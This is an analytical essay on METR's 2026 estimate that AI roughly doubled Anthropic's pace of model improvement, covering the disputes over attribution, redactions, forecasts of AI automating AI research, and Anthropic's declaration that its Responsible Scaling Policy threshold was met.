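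There may be a simpler explanation. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that the industry's best models had already begun improving about twice as fast as before in mid-to-late 2024. OpenAI's reasoning models caused this, and Anthropic's models showed no such change at the time. METR's comparison period began in March 2024, so it includes many months of this faster progress for the industry as a whole, which would make any later acceleration look smaller.

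### From 1.9 to "about twice as fast"

Most of METR's team judged, from the AECI benchmark result and other evidence, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate. METR would not have been surprised by a rate nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. Some of the other evidence may have made the team more confident than the benchmark analysis alone would justify, but readers cannot tell by how much, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

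Chan and Huamani use "well-specified" to describe tasks that a program or a language model can grade, such as getting code to pass a set of tests. They contrast these with messy tasks that have no clear definition of success, which would include deciding which research project a team should work on for the next month. The limit to well-specified tasks is important because companies can most easily train models on tasks they can grade automatically, so models may improve faster on those than on others. METR said that the link between its benchmark results and broader real-world capability was uncertain.

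The limit matters less for AI research than for many other jobs, because much of the daily work is writing code and running experiments with measurable results. But it matters for the RSP, which sets its threshold in terms of "AI aggregate capabilities". Doubling the pace of gradable tasks would double the overall pace only if messy tasks sped up as much.

### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

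METR guessed that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, and called this judgement substantially uncertain. If the pace has doubled, AI's share of the increase is 0.8 times the old pace. Without AI, Anthropic would still be improving its models at 1.2 times the old pace because of other changes. If the RSP's comparison is with today's pace without AI, the threshold would be 2.4 times the old pace instead of two.

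Measuring the pace requires dated scores and some statistical assumptions, but attributing it to AI also requires estimating what Anthropic would have done without Claude, which nobody can observe. The possible causes are also hard to separate because the company hired people, acquired chips, improved its training methods and began using much stronger models internally, all within about a year.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in Anthropic's training compute as an explanation for the speed-up. Hiring is harder to rule out, and Brinsa reports that one researcher called it probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they now try far more of them. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

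Brinsa also describes informal Slack polls in which Anthropic's staff voted with emoji. In October, they estimated on average that the company's best internal model had sped up their own work about 12-fold. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Like Anthropic's March survey, the polls were about how fast people work, not how fast the models improve, and the staff who use AI most may have been the most likely to vote.

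METR thought that factors other than AI probably played a large role when progress first sped up in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the higher pace by October 2026. This could well be true, since a new training method might produce a burst of progress that would normally fade as researchers use up the easy improvements, and help from better models could then keep the pace up. But if so, the original acceleration is weak evidence about AI's role. METR's argument depends on why the pace stayed high, and Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted version, notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing that to AI.

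nostalgebraist raises the most serious doubt about that step. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024 and kept up the new pace, at a time when AI agents were too weak for anyone to credit them with it. The usual explanation is that OpenAI had learned to train reasoning models with large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models went through a similar change about a year later, with a sudden doubling followed by steady progress at the new rate. nostalgebraist asks why this should not be the same improvement in training, arriving later at Anthropic.

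OpenAI's example shows that a faster pace can last for at least a year without much help from AI, so its persistence at Anthropic is weak evidence that AI caused it. The two speed-ups may still have had different causes. By 2026 Anthropic's staff were using AI far more heavily than OpenAI's had in 2024, and METR had seen internal data on training and algorithmic progress that should help to distinguish the explanations. Readers who trust METR's judgement should probably still think that AI is the main cause, though with less confidence than the 80% figure suggests. The public data alone give much less reason to prefer METR's explanation to nostalgebraist's.

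Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI made Anthropic's researchers faster but argues that METR gives it too much credit. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and a company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more of it. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt, in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

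(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI quadruples effective labour and nothing else changes, the pace of software progress rises about 2.1-fold (4^0.55). If the company also quadruples its research compute, the pace rises fourfold. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of that gain and compute for 45%. Applying that split to METR's 80% gives AI a share of about 44%, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that its share is below half.

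This corrects METR if Anthropic would have bought the extra research compute without AI, since AI would then deserve less credit for the fourfold gain. But on Tadepalli's own account, the company had reason to expand its compute because AI had made researchers more productive. If it would not otherwise have bought the compute, the whole gain depends on AI, and the correction only divides the credit differently. The distinction matters for regulation because, if research compute contributes this much, limiting it would slow progress even where nobody can limit how researchers use AI. It matters less for Anthropic's threshold, which requires only that AI be a plausible and substantial cause. A 44% share would probably meet that threshold, but AI's contribution would not if nostalgebraist's explanation accounted for most of the acceleration.

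### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended significantly on it. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions.

METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. The withheld material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR also gave no figures for the acceleration at individual stages of training, or for AI's share of it. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

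Outsiders can still check part of the main result by testing the public models and calculating their capability scores, or by refitting the points on METR's chart, as dprkay did. The late-2025 change in Anthropic's pace is visible in Epoch AI's ordinary index, as nostalgebraist notes. On 20 November METR staff added evidence from public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The paper's full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

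But the parts of the assessment with the most serious implications are the hardest to check. Outsiders cannot verify the unreleased models' scores, which make a lasting acceleration look more likely than a single jump. They also cannot see METR's reasons for attributing most of the current speed-up to AI, or the analysis behind its statement that it had found no bottlenecks holding progress back.

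According to METR, Anthropic wanted to prevent confidential details from helping its rivals go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who is responsible for carrying out the RSP, wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster.

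This reason has some force even for people who don't care about Anthropic's profits. If the evidence revealed which parts of training had improved most, or how Anthropic used Claude to improve them, publishing it could speed up the race that METR's findings make more worrying. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's lead, so an outsider cannot tell how many of them safety alone would justify. METR reported this reason without endorsing it and said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

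Brinsa complains that "the public got the verdict without the evidence". Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if there would have been no study without them. He reads METR as implying that its full case is stronger than the figures it was allowed to publish. That may be so, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure about it. Publishing everything might therefore not settle the matter, though ambiguous evidence is also the kind that benefits most from review by a second group of experts.

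Mowshowitz suggested that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. In Britain, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask for an unredacted copy. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, citing commercial sensitivity and the risk of accelerating other developers. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made the work hard for others to verify. Anthropic "continue[s] to assess" that trade-off, White added.

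Byrne (2026) replied the same day, narrowing the request to a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne recognised the case for not publishing sensitive material but argued that Anthropic could still show it privately to a committee with a duty to scrutinise AI. Byrne added that the refusal reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne has the stronger argument on the narrower request. The risk that rivals will learn from the evidence is a reason to keep it confidential and limit who sees it, and Anthropic had already shown it to METR on those terms. A parliamentary committee may be more likely to leak than a specialist nonprofit, and its members may need technical help to judge what they read. Anthropic could reduce both problems by letting a few cleared experts examine the evidence for the committee, but White's letter offered no such arrangement.

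## What a doubled pace of progress implies

The day after METR published its estimate, Cotra argued that a doubled pace matters much more than it sounds. If AI has roughly doubled the speed at which Anthropic's models improve, it must be making the company's researchers perhaps ten times as fast. If each gain in speed also brings the next one sooner, a naive extrapolation leads within a year to superintelligence, AI that surpasses the best human experts in practically every field. The tenfold figure describes the present and follows from a short calculation. Most of the dispute is about the forecast's assumption that gains in speed will compound.

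### From a doubled pace to a tenfold labour uplift

Cotra starts from effective compute, the measure of capability that Anthropic used in the 2024 version of its policy:

effective compute = training compute × compute multipliers

A compute multiplier is an improvement in method that gives the same capability for less computing power. In the RSP's example, training compute and methods each bring a threefold gain a year, or ninefold together, so a doubled pace means an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, so training compute still contributes a factor of 3. Compute multipliers must therefore contribute the other factor of 27 (3 × 3 × 3), which means improving three times as fast as usual.

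The answer is a little lower if better methods normally contribute more than extra chips do. Anthropic's 2024 estimates of growth (4.2-fold a year from computing power and 8.4-fold from methods) give about 2.7. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Cotra combines researchers' labour and computing power for experiments in a formula of the same kind as Greenblatt's, which economists call a Cobb-Douglas function:

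pace of new multipliers = (labour)^w × (experiment compute)^(1 − w)

Here w is the weight on labour, and each quantity is a multiple of its level without AI. If experiment compute stays the same, the labour uplift that a given speed-up requires is

labour uplift = (speed-up of multipliers)^(1/w)

Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, so w is 0.5 and the uplift is the square of the speed-up. For multipliers to arrive two to three times as fast, researchers would then have to work four to nine times as fast. The result depends heavily on w, which nobody has measured well.

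| Weight on labour (w) | Uplift if multipliers arrive 2 times as fast | 2.5 times | 3 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 10 | 21 | 39 |
| 0.4 | 5.7 | 9.9 | 16 |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.55 (Greenblatt) | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |

The weight may be below 0.5. Tadepalli cites Epoch AI estimates that AI companies spend less on staff than on research compute. If companies spend on each input roughly in proportion to what it contributes, labour contributes less than half, and a doubled pace implies a larger uplift than Cotra suggests.

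METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3 or of 3, and this uncertainty matters at least as much. With Cotra's equal weights, and with chips and methods normally contributing equally, a speed-up of 1.3 implies an uplift of 2.6, and a speed-up of 3 implies an uplift of 25.

Cotra then adjusts the estimate upwards because researchers use up the easy ideas first. Suppose that each normal year of progress makes the next year's worth 40% harder, so research effort (labour plus experiments) has to grow by 40% a year to keep the same pace. Hiring and new chips usually cover that. If multipliers now arrive 2.5 times as fast, researchers get through two and a half years' worth of ideas in a year, and effort has to grow 2.3-fold. Hiring and chips still supply a factor of 1.4, so AI has to supply the remaining factor of 1.66. If labour and experiments have equal weight, that requires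 labour to grow by a factor of 1.66², or about 2.7. The uplift would have to rise from 6.3 to about 10 after six months and 17 after a year to keep progress at its new speed.

The 40% is invented, but the example shows why Cotra puts the uplift today, several months into the acceleration, at perhaps 10. Cotra calls this figure very uncertain and says it could plausibly be substantially higher or lower.

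### Do Anthropic's researchers really work ten times as fast?

Cotra finds that the calculation lines up surprisingly well with the uplift of about 12 that Anthropic's staff reported in their informal polls.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In its May review, METR had already cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to questions like these. The calculation is also so flexible that it would have matched almost any figure, since the values in the table alone range from about 3 to 39.

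The staff may also have meant something different by their answers. Cotra's tenfold uplift is as if each researcher could think, read and type ten times as fast. That is a bigger gain than having ten times as many researchers, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people. Someone who runs 12 times as many experiments as before, but takes just as long to interpret the results, has an uplift much smaller than 12 in this sense.

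By that definition, an uplift of ten requires that the work AI does not speed up already took less than a tenth of a researcher's time. In September Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports its estimate that Claude "leads" more than 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. If that work used to take 26% of researchers' time and now took none, they would be only 1.35 times as fast. To reach ten, they would also have to do the other 74% more than seven times as fast. That is possible, because Claude also helps with work it does not lead, and the share it leads had probably grown by October. But an uplift of around five seems more plausible, and the formula gives that figure if labour has a somewhat higher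 weight or the overall speed-up is somewhat below two.

A fivefold speedup would still be extraordinary. Cotra's basic point that researchers must have sped up by much more than model progress has holds for every row of the table.

### What it takes for acceleration to compound

By default, Cotra expects better models to speed researchers up further, which will bring better models again. The consequences depend on how strong this feedback is. Suppose the pace doubles whenever Anthropic completes another two normal years of progress. At today's doubled pace, the next two years' worth takes 12 months, the two after that take six, and the two after that take three. After 21 months the company has made six years of progress, compared with three and a half at a constant doubled pace. If the pace instead doubles with every single year's worth, the steps take six months, three months, six weeks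 and so on, and the infinite series adds up to one year. Real progress can't be infinite, so the feedback has to weaken at some point, but the models could be far beyond human experts by then.

Progress keeps accelerating only if the labour uplift from AI grows fast enough to more than offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In the earlier example, each year's worth of progress makes the next one 40% harder to achieve. With equal weights and no extra people or chips, the labour uplift must grow by a factor of 1.4², or about 2, with each year's worth of progress just to maintain the pace. If it triples, the pace rises by 24% and the acceleration compounds. If it grows by only 50%, the pace drops by about 13% and the acceleration fades.

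A lower weight on labour means that today's doubled pace implies a larger uplift, but also that the uplift must grow faster to keep the pace from falling. With a weight of 0.3, the implied uplift would be very large, and it would have to more than triple with each year's worth of progress. With a weight of 0.7, it would have to grow by only about 60%. So the larger the uplift someone infers from METR's result, the less confident they should be that it will compound.

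The staff's own reports are of little help in judging whether progress is compounding. The figure they reported tripled in seven months, from about 4 in Anthropic's March survey to about 12 in October. If multipliers were arriving 2.5 times as fast as normal, those months brought nearly a year and a half of normal improvement, and the uplift in the example had to grow 2.7-fold in that time to hold the pace. Tripling would be just enough for compounding, but the survey and the polls are not comparable enough to distinguish 3 from 2.7.

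Cotra says the one-year forecast follows if acceleration compounds, but calls it naive. Cotra did not see the evidence that Anthropic redacted. Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, reads "naively" as acknowledging that the extrapolation oversimplifies, but still wants an emergency stop almost immediately. Mowshowitz also writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but adds that the estimates could be wrong, research could hit a bottleneck, or governments or the companies themselves could stop it.

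### Forecasts that do not need compounding

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts five days after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer that AI alone has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, which puts the company five months ahead of the scenario. They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

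Several of their methods leave out any further speed-up from automation.

| Method | Includes further speed-up from automation? | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extend the recent rate of progress in a straight line | No | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's self-reported labour uplift exponentially | No | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | No | Late 2027 |
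| A simple model by Tom Davidson, which assumes that software progress can accelerate without more chips | Yes | During 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only the runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 | Yes | February 2027 (median) |

Even without compounding, recent trends point to automated AI research within about two years if they continue. It is far from certain that they will, because holding the new pace may require a steadily growing uplift. The five methods are also less independent than they appear in the table, because they all rely on METR's estimate or on figures from Anthropic. Davidson's model, which most resembles Cotra's extrapolation, gives superintelligence in about a year, but only if software progress can compound.

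Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. Lifland and colleagues concluded that their model had been wrong and looked for the reason. They could also have given more weight to the possibility that the measurement was too high. METR's range is wide enough that a forecaster who found 1.7 very surprising should probably settle between the old forecast and the new estimate. Their results are sensitive to such details, and the superhuman researcher arrived later when they also assumed that AI had sped up progress by a factor of only 1.2 in May.

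### Computing power for experiments

The most concrete objection to Cotra is that ideas have little value until someone tests them. One researcher told METR that staff were "no longer bottlenecked on code", only on ideas and computing power. If Anthropic expanded its research compute in step with its labour, as Tadepalli thinks a sensible company would, the pace of new multipliers would rise in proportion to both. Finding multipliers two to three times as fast would then require only two to three times the labour, instead of four to nine times.

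That would make the polls look badly inflated. With equal weights, a tenfold uplift and twice the experiment compute should make multipliers arrive about 4.5 times as fast, well above the two to three times that Cotra infers. Either the staff are not ten times as fast or the depletion of ideas has already offset much of the gain, and neither explanation supports rapid compounding.

METR did not expect experiment compute to become a serious bottleneck over the following 12 months. Tadepalli answers that this is true because Anthropic can buy more chips or take them from other uses, which makes computing power a cause of the acceleration as well as a condition for it. Tadepalli concedes that the calculation assumes, probably wrongly, that chips do not become more expensive as the company uses more of them. If the cost rises steeply, Anthropic will have added less research compute, and AI accounts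 for more of the past year's acceleration. But steeply rising costs would also make the feedback harder to sustain, because software can improve in weeks while a chip factory takes years to build.

Cotra's formula may also overstate how much extra labour speeds up research. It implies that a hundredfold uplift makes research ten times as fast even if the company adds no chips. This is reasonable up to a point, because faster researchers can choose their experiments more carefully and write more efficient code. But if each new method needs at least one large training run to show that it works, computing power limits the pace of research no matter how much labour is added. Nobody outside the companies knows how close Anthropic is to that limit.

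The evidence on diminishing returns is also limited. METR found no obvious bottleneck over the next year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, treats this as a reason to consider METR's central finding significant, despite the wide range of its estimates. The lack of an obvious bottleneck counts against the view that progress is about to stall. But the acceleration is only about a year old, and Anthropic redacted the analysis behind METR's statement.

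### Work that nobody can grade automatically

METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on these tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take recursive self-improvement seriously, but object that most attempts to measure progress towards it use tasks where success is easy to verify. In their project CRUX, they asked AI agents to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the resulting papers.

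This is good evidence that the agents could not yet replace a researcher. It is weaker evidence about whether they can speed up Anthropic's research, because Anthropic needs training methods that work rather than papers that satisfy reviewers, and its staff can supply the judgement the agents lack.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) reports how agents performed in the company's own research. In October, they completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. If agents had taken over 46% of all research work and been useless for the rest, researchers would be about 1.9 times as fast. The true speedup could be higher, because agents can also help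 with tasks they don't finish. But researchers presumably give agents the tasks that suit them best, which makes 46% an overestimate for research as a whole.

A success rate that doubles in seven months fits Cotra's view, but a sceptic can point to the 25% rate on one essential kind of work. A project that needs every kind of work still has to wait for the slowest.

Patel has the best reply to the objection about open-ended work. AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem without showing much ability to ask deep questions or found new fields, but Patel thinks this limitation matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians mostly want understanding, so they value a proof of an obscure conjecture mainly for the theory it leads to. AI companies want to know whether a recipe trains a better model and hardly care why, so they would benefit enormously from AI that could try thousands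 of combinations of known ideas. On this argument, AI could automate most of the research that matters to Anthropic even if reviewers kept rejecting the papers it wrote.

The argument persuaded Patel, who earlier in the year would have put superintelligence most of a decade away and now expects it by 2030. It is a good answer to Kapoor and colleagues but a poor one to Tadepalli. A computer can check a finished proof with little computing power, but testing a training recipe takes much more, and a recipe that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Anthropic had a similar problem in April, when its agents' method for supervising stronger models did not transfer cleanly to production scale.

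Even if AI research were fully automated, superintelligence might not follow. Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three claims that people often hold together: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives. METR's findings bear only on the first. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes the same complaint about the AI Futures Project's forecast. To outdo experts in other fields, an AI may need data that companies can collect only slowly, and METR did not study that. Tadepalli had at first largely confirmed METR's findings but became less comfortable with that position on reflection.

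Cotra is probably right that AI has made Anthropic's researchers several times faster. The forecast of superintelligence within a year is much less certain, because it depends on strong feedback, enough chips, and skills that carry over to other fields, all in 2027.

### What would favour each side by late 2027

The most direct test is to repeat METR's measurement. Anthropic's capability score rose by about 29 points in the year to October 2026. If the acceleration compounds, the score should rise clearly more the following year, perhaps by 45 points or more. Another rise of about 29 would mean that AI's help was only offsetting the depletion of ideas, and a fall towards the old rate of 15 points a year would suggest that a new training method had caused much of the jump. Evaluators would need harder benchmarks, since scores near 100% could hide an acceleration.

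It would also help to compare how much research AI does with how fast the models improve. Anthropic has proposed to track the share of research that AI leads, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. If Claude's share rose from 26% to 80% and the pace stayed at about double, that would be strong evidence of a bottleneck elsewhere. If the pace rose only when research received more chips, Tadepalli would have the better explanation. If the pace kept rising while research compute grew at its usual rate, that would be the best evidence for Cotra's view.

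Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly with newer models. The objection from open-ended work will become much weaker if expert reviewers begin to accept the agents' papers, or if a model meets the standard Epoch AI sets for its own staff. It will become stronger if benchmark scores keep rising quickly while these results barely improve.

Some predictions will not show which side is right. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, summarises a November debate between Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and the researcher Ege Erdil. Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he still expects that by next year AI will beat any video game on the Steam store and fold laundry with robots at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence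 in 2027 and would hardly be surprised by either achievement. It would be more informative if no superhuman AI researcher existed at the end of 2027, because Lifland and colleagues all think one will probably exist by then.

The AI Futures forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and Anthropic expects its own measures to shift if companies agree to pace development. If progress slowed because companies chose to hold it back, that would not be evidence that acceleration cannot compound.

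## 10 November 2026: Anthropic declares the threshold met

Anthropic changed only a few sentences about the threshold in its second amendment. Zinner, who compares the three public versions of the passage, finds that Anthropic removed "may imminently meet". Anthropic wrote instead that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on its observations of current models.

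| Subject | 2 November | 10 November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The acceleration threshold | Anthropic "may imminently meet" it | Anthropic has determined that it has met it |
| Stated basis | Internal estimates and expected future models | Expected future models and the overall rate of progress |
| Current models | Anthropic has designated none as exceeding the threshold | Sentence removed |
| Underlying data | Anthropic is still assessing them | Unchanged |
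| Past accelerations | Anthropic had failed to notice one until afterwards | Unchanged |

Removing the sentence about current models did not imply that one of them had met the threshold. Anthropic had written the day before that it did not think Claude Mythos 5.2 met it, and may have cut the sentence because it would have read oddly beside the new finding. But the sentence had covered every current model, including any that Anthropic used only internally, while the documentation for Mythos 5.2 assessed only that model. The new passage left investors without a clear statement about the unreleased models.

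Anthropic kept the sentence "We continue to assess the underlying data", which is unusual alongside a formal finding. It makes more sense if the finding is mainly about the future, because the company could still be working out whether the pace had already doubled. Anthropic also said it was "evaluating the implications" and would report further.

### A finding that Anthropic announced only to investors

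Two days after the filing, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom. The latest dated entry on the company's RSP page was the August Risk Report. Anthropic says there that it will use the page "to inform the public of any developments", and the first finding that AI was dramatically accelerating AI development seems to be one.

The share sale probably led Anthropic to announce the news earlier than its safety policy required. Under the policy, Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months and discussing in each whether it has crossed the relevant thresholds. After the mid-August report, the next was due by about mid-February 2027. A separate 30-day deadline applies when Anthropic determines that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has publicly analysed, but the November determination was about models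 Anthropic expected in the future.

Even so, the news spread slowly. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) ("Anthropic has activated part of its safety framework ahead of its IPO") relays a Financial Times report published on the eve of trading, more than a week after the filing. Its wording suggests that Anthropic had only just made the decision.

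### How an expectation can meet the threshold

Anthropic did not claim that its models could replace its whole research staff, which is one of the policy's two ways to meet the threshold. It had written in the Mythos 5.2 documentation that the model did not seem close to doing so.

Anthropic used the other route, a doubled pace of progress, which it may "observe or expect". It needed the words "or expect" to make this determination on the basis it gave. It explained in the filing that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators", which show a faster pace only months after it begins.

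Anthropic's stated basis for the finding is ambiguous. Anthropic may have expected a doubling both from future models and in its overall rate of progress, which would make the whole finding a forecast. Or it may have relied partly on a forecast about future models and partly on its actual rate of progress across models. The second reading seems slightly more natural, because Anthropic also wrote that its use of AI "has already been accelerating our research and development". On either reading, Anthropic did not say that the pace had already doubled.

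### What the determination claims

Anthropic did not claim that Claude could build its successor without people, which is how the company had defined recursive self-improvement in June. It also did not claim that its researchers were twice as productive, that AI was the only cause of the acceleration, or that the risk of catastrophe had reached any particular level.

However, Anthropic claimed more than that AI was very useful. It could not consistently declare the threshold met by this route unless it believed that all of the policy's conditions held, although it did not go through them one by one in the quoted passage.

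The condition that the trend must seem "likely to lead to even greater acceleration" matters most for the dispute over whether gains in speed will compound. A company that expected AI to double the pace of research once and then only offset its growing difficulty would have no grounds for the determination. Anthropic has therefore formally taken the view that further acceleration is likely. This is a much weaker claim than Cotra's naive extrapolation to superintelligence within a year, since an acceleration can continue for a while and then fade.

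This also makes it harder to claim that the determination had nothing to do with recursive self-improvement. Anthropic wrote in the policy's changelog that the threshold is meant to capture the "onset" of a dramatic form of it. It would be fair to write that Anthropic thinks a process that could lead to Claude improving itself has begun or soon will, but a headline announcing that Claude already does so would be wrong.

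### What changed in eight days?

Anthropic has not publicly explained why it moved in eight days from "may imminently meet" to a determination that the threshold had been met. The documents show only the order of events, so any explanation is an inference from that order and the documents' wording. METR finished its work at Anthropic on 29 October, Anthropic filed its first amendment on 2 November, and METR published on 5 November. Anthropic dated the Mythos 5.2 documentation 9 November and filed the second amendment the next day.

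Eight more days of progress could not have changed the company's mind. At about 29 points a year, the recent pace on Anthropic's capability index, eight days add roughly 0.6 of a point, too little for benchmarks to detect. New internal data could have changed it, but only by revealing something about work already done, such as an early test of a model still in training. A company preparing its next model would receive such results all the time, but Anthropic did not cite any new result.

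METR's report was the most visible event between the two filings, but it may not have prompted the declaration, because Anthropic probably knew most of its contents by 2 November. METR had finished collecting evidence four days earlier, much of that evidence was Anthropic's own, and Anthropic had the right to redact the text before publication. The report also mainly measured progress up to October, while Anthropic's stated basis emphasised what it expected next.

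Publication may still have given Anthropic a reason to settle the question quickly, even if METR had told the company nothing new. From 5 November, anyone could read that METR thought it "plausible" that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold. A prospectus that still described the threshold as something the company might soon meet would have looked out of date.

The duty to keep a prospectus accurate works in a similar way. Once Anthropic had concluded that it had met the threshold, its lawyers could hardly keep a sentence that presented this as a possibility, though the duty cannot explain why the company reached that conclusion. The sale also imposed a deadline that the RSP lacks. Anthropic's shares began trading nine days after the second amendment, so if the company was close to a decision, it had good reason to make it before investors bought the stock.

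The remaining possibility is that Anthropic revised its forecast. The basis it gave barely changed between the two filings, which makes the first warning rather strange. The test counts expectations, so if Anthropic already expected future models to double the pace, it had already met the test. "May imminently meet" makes sense only if Anthropic was not yet confident enough or had not finished deciding.

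A small change would have been enough in either case. If "expect" means "think more likely than not", for example, and Anthropic had put the chance of a doubling at 45% on 2 November and 55% on 10 November, that rise would have turned the filing's warning into a determination. The policy does not specify how confident Anthropic must be, and it leaves "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application" to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the policy. That officer could have decided what "expect" requires and reached the determination without any change in the forecast.

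Most likely, Anthropic's forecast was already close to the threshold and the share sale forced a decision. The similar basis in the two filings supports this. The Mythos 5.2 documentation also says that Anthropic planned "to publish more soon on overall trends in acceleration", so the company was evidently already working on the wider question before it filed. But a surprising result from a new model would fit the public documents almost as well.

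### Whether the determination came late

On 6 November, four days before the second amendment, Cotra wrote that the threshold appeared to have "already been crossed". METR's estimate was too uncertain to establish this, and Cotra compared the current pace only with the historical pace. If the threshold also requires Anthropic to double the pace it would now expect without AI, the measured speed-up may have fallen short.

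That stricter comparison could explain why Anthropic relied on expectations even after METR had estimated a pace about twice the old one. Anthropic has not said so, but it might have agreed with the estimate and still thought the observed pace did not meet the test.

Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by 15 July, according to a METR statement reported by Zinner. This makes the case for a July date weaker than METR's word "plausible" might suggest. If the researchers were wrong, the determination came 118 days late.

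By September the delay is harder to defend. In the August Risk Report, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI caused the original speed-up in 2025. But it also believed that its models had been "a key factor" in keeping the faster pace going, which comes close to conceding that automation was a substantial cause. The remaining question was whether the pace had doubled or would double, and Anthropic's private central estimate was already just below a doubling. Anyone who started from that estimate and expected AI to speed up research even slightly more should have expected the pace to double.

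Amodei's essay of 12 September described drastically faster progress, which suggests that he expected at least a doubling. The essay was not a formal finding under the RSP, and it gave no figure for the pace. But it is hard to reconcile with the view that Anthropic did not yet expect a doubling. Anthropic made its determination 59 days after the essay.

The criticism is therefore mostly right, though it applies more to a delay of about two months than to one of four. The delay probably had little effect on Anthropic's safeguards, because the determination mainly triggers work the company had already planned. It affected outsiders more, since they could have used the time to demand evidence or prepare rules. Investors were better off than the general public because they at least received the finding before trading began.

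### Whether it is only a forecast

Anthropic declared the threshold met because of models that did not yet exist. Forecasts have counted under its rules since 2024, so the company did not invent this option just before its share sale.

The objection is much stronger as a complaint about evidence. As Zinner points out, Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR had seen some of Anthropic's forecasts but could not discuss them. Its published estimate covered only the pace in October and was not an endorsement of Anthropic's determination, which came five days later.

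As a result, nobody outside the company can tell whether the forecast is wrong. If Anthropic's progress in 2027 is only 1.5 times the old pace, the company could say the doubling is still to come. Anthropic set no date by which the acceleration should appear, and the policy has no procedure for withdrawing a determination if it doesn't.

Anthropic could fix much of this without revealing how it trains its models. It could publish the pace it expects, by what date, and how confident it is. From a statement such as "we see a 70% chance that progress will have doubled by June 2027", rivals might learn something about Anthropic's prospects, but very little about how to match them.

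## The security and oversight measures tied to the threshold

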